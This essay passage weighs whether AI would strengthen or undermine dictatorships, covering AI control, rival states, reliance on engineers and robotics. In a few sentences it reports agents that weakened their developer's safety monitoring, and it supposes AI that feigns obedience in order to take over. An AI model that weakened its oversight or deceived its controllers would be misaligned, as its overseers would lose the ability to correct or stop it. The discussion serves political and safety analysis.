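A dictator could not rely on an AI system he cannot control to protect the regime. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern largely by threatening people and inspiring loyalty to the nation or the Party, and neither method works on software. The police cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or imprison it, and it may be able to copy itself or move abroad.

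The argument about punishment is weaker than it looks. Developers control AI by training it, testing it, limiting what it can access and switching it off, none of which requires it to feel fear or loyalty. A lack of feeling could even help a dictator, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at crowds they sympathise with.

Veitch is more convincing when he says that AI may develop in ways its makers cannot predict. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An army could not rely on weapons that did the same. A fault in a shared model could affect every machine that ran it, whereas a rebellious general takes perhaps one division with him.

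That risk might persuade a cautious ruler to keep human commanders, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else. Forethought argues that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, they may permanently lose power to it. A dictator might also stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be obedient, and the coup could succeed for a time before the AI took over. In both cases the dictator would not rule forever, but the public would not regain its freedom.

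### Rival states and remaining workers

Foreign governments could prevent one dictatorship from gaining the unchallenged dominance that the lock-in argument assumes. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, so neither country has a safe lead. Forethought and Amodei both reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research. If that does not happen, rivals with equal AI could search a dictatorship's machine army for flaws. A single flaw would do more damage if more of the army shared the same software.

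Foreign rivals of equal strength would not necessarily help people inside the country. Foreign hackers might weaken the regime's machines, but a government with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation. Rival AI is therefore a good objection to permanent world rule, but a weaker one to permanent dictatorship in a single country.

Drones and data centres also need people to make the chips, keep the power on and replace broken parts. By Svolik's reasoning, anyone the regime cannot do without gains influence over it, so a ruler who dismissed the generals might become dependent on engineers.

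Soldiers can refuse orders during a crackdown, whereas a strike by engineers would usually take longer to weaken an automated force. Stopping work at a chip factory would not ground drones that already had their chips. Power station workers could disrupt the system faster, but a ruler could keep backup generators for the most important sites. A strike could still bring down the system over months or years, so technicians would be a greater obstacle to permanent rule than to a single crackdown.

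Forethought assumes that robots will eventually do this physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, but acknowledges that they need significant technical progress to match people at every task. The last two requirements of durable control therefore depend on robotics as well as on AI that can read files and messages.

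Until such robots exist, a ruler who wants to replace soldiers and officials needs their help to do it. Generals would have to approve the drones, and ministries would have to hand over their work. They could still stop the ruler then, and would have good reason to, since they would otherwise lose their influence and perhaps their lives. But each purchase might look like routine modernisation, and an official who objected alone would take a great risk. Stalin's colleagues faced a similar choice while he was still first among equals, and they let him become too strong to remove.
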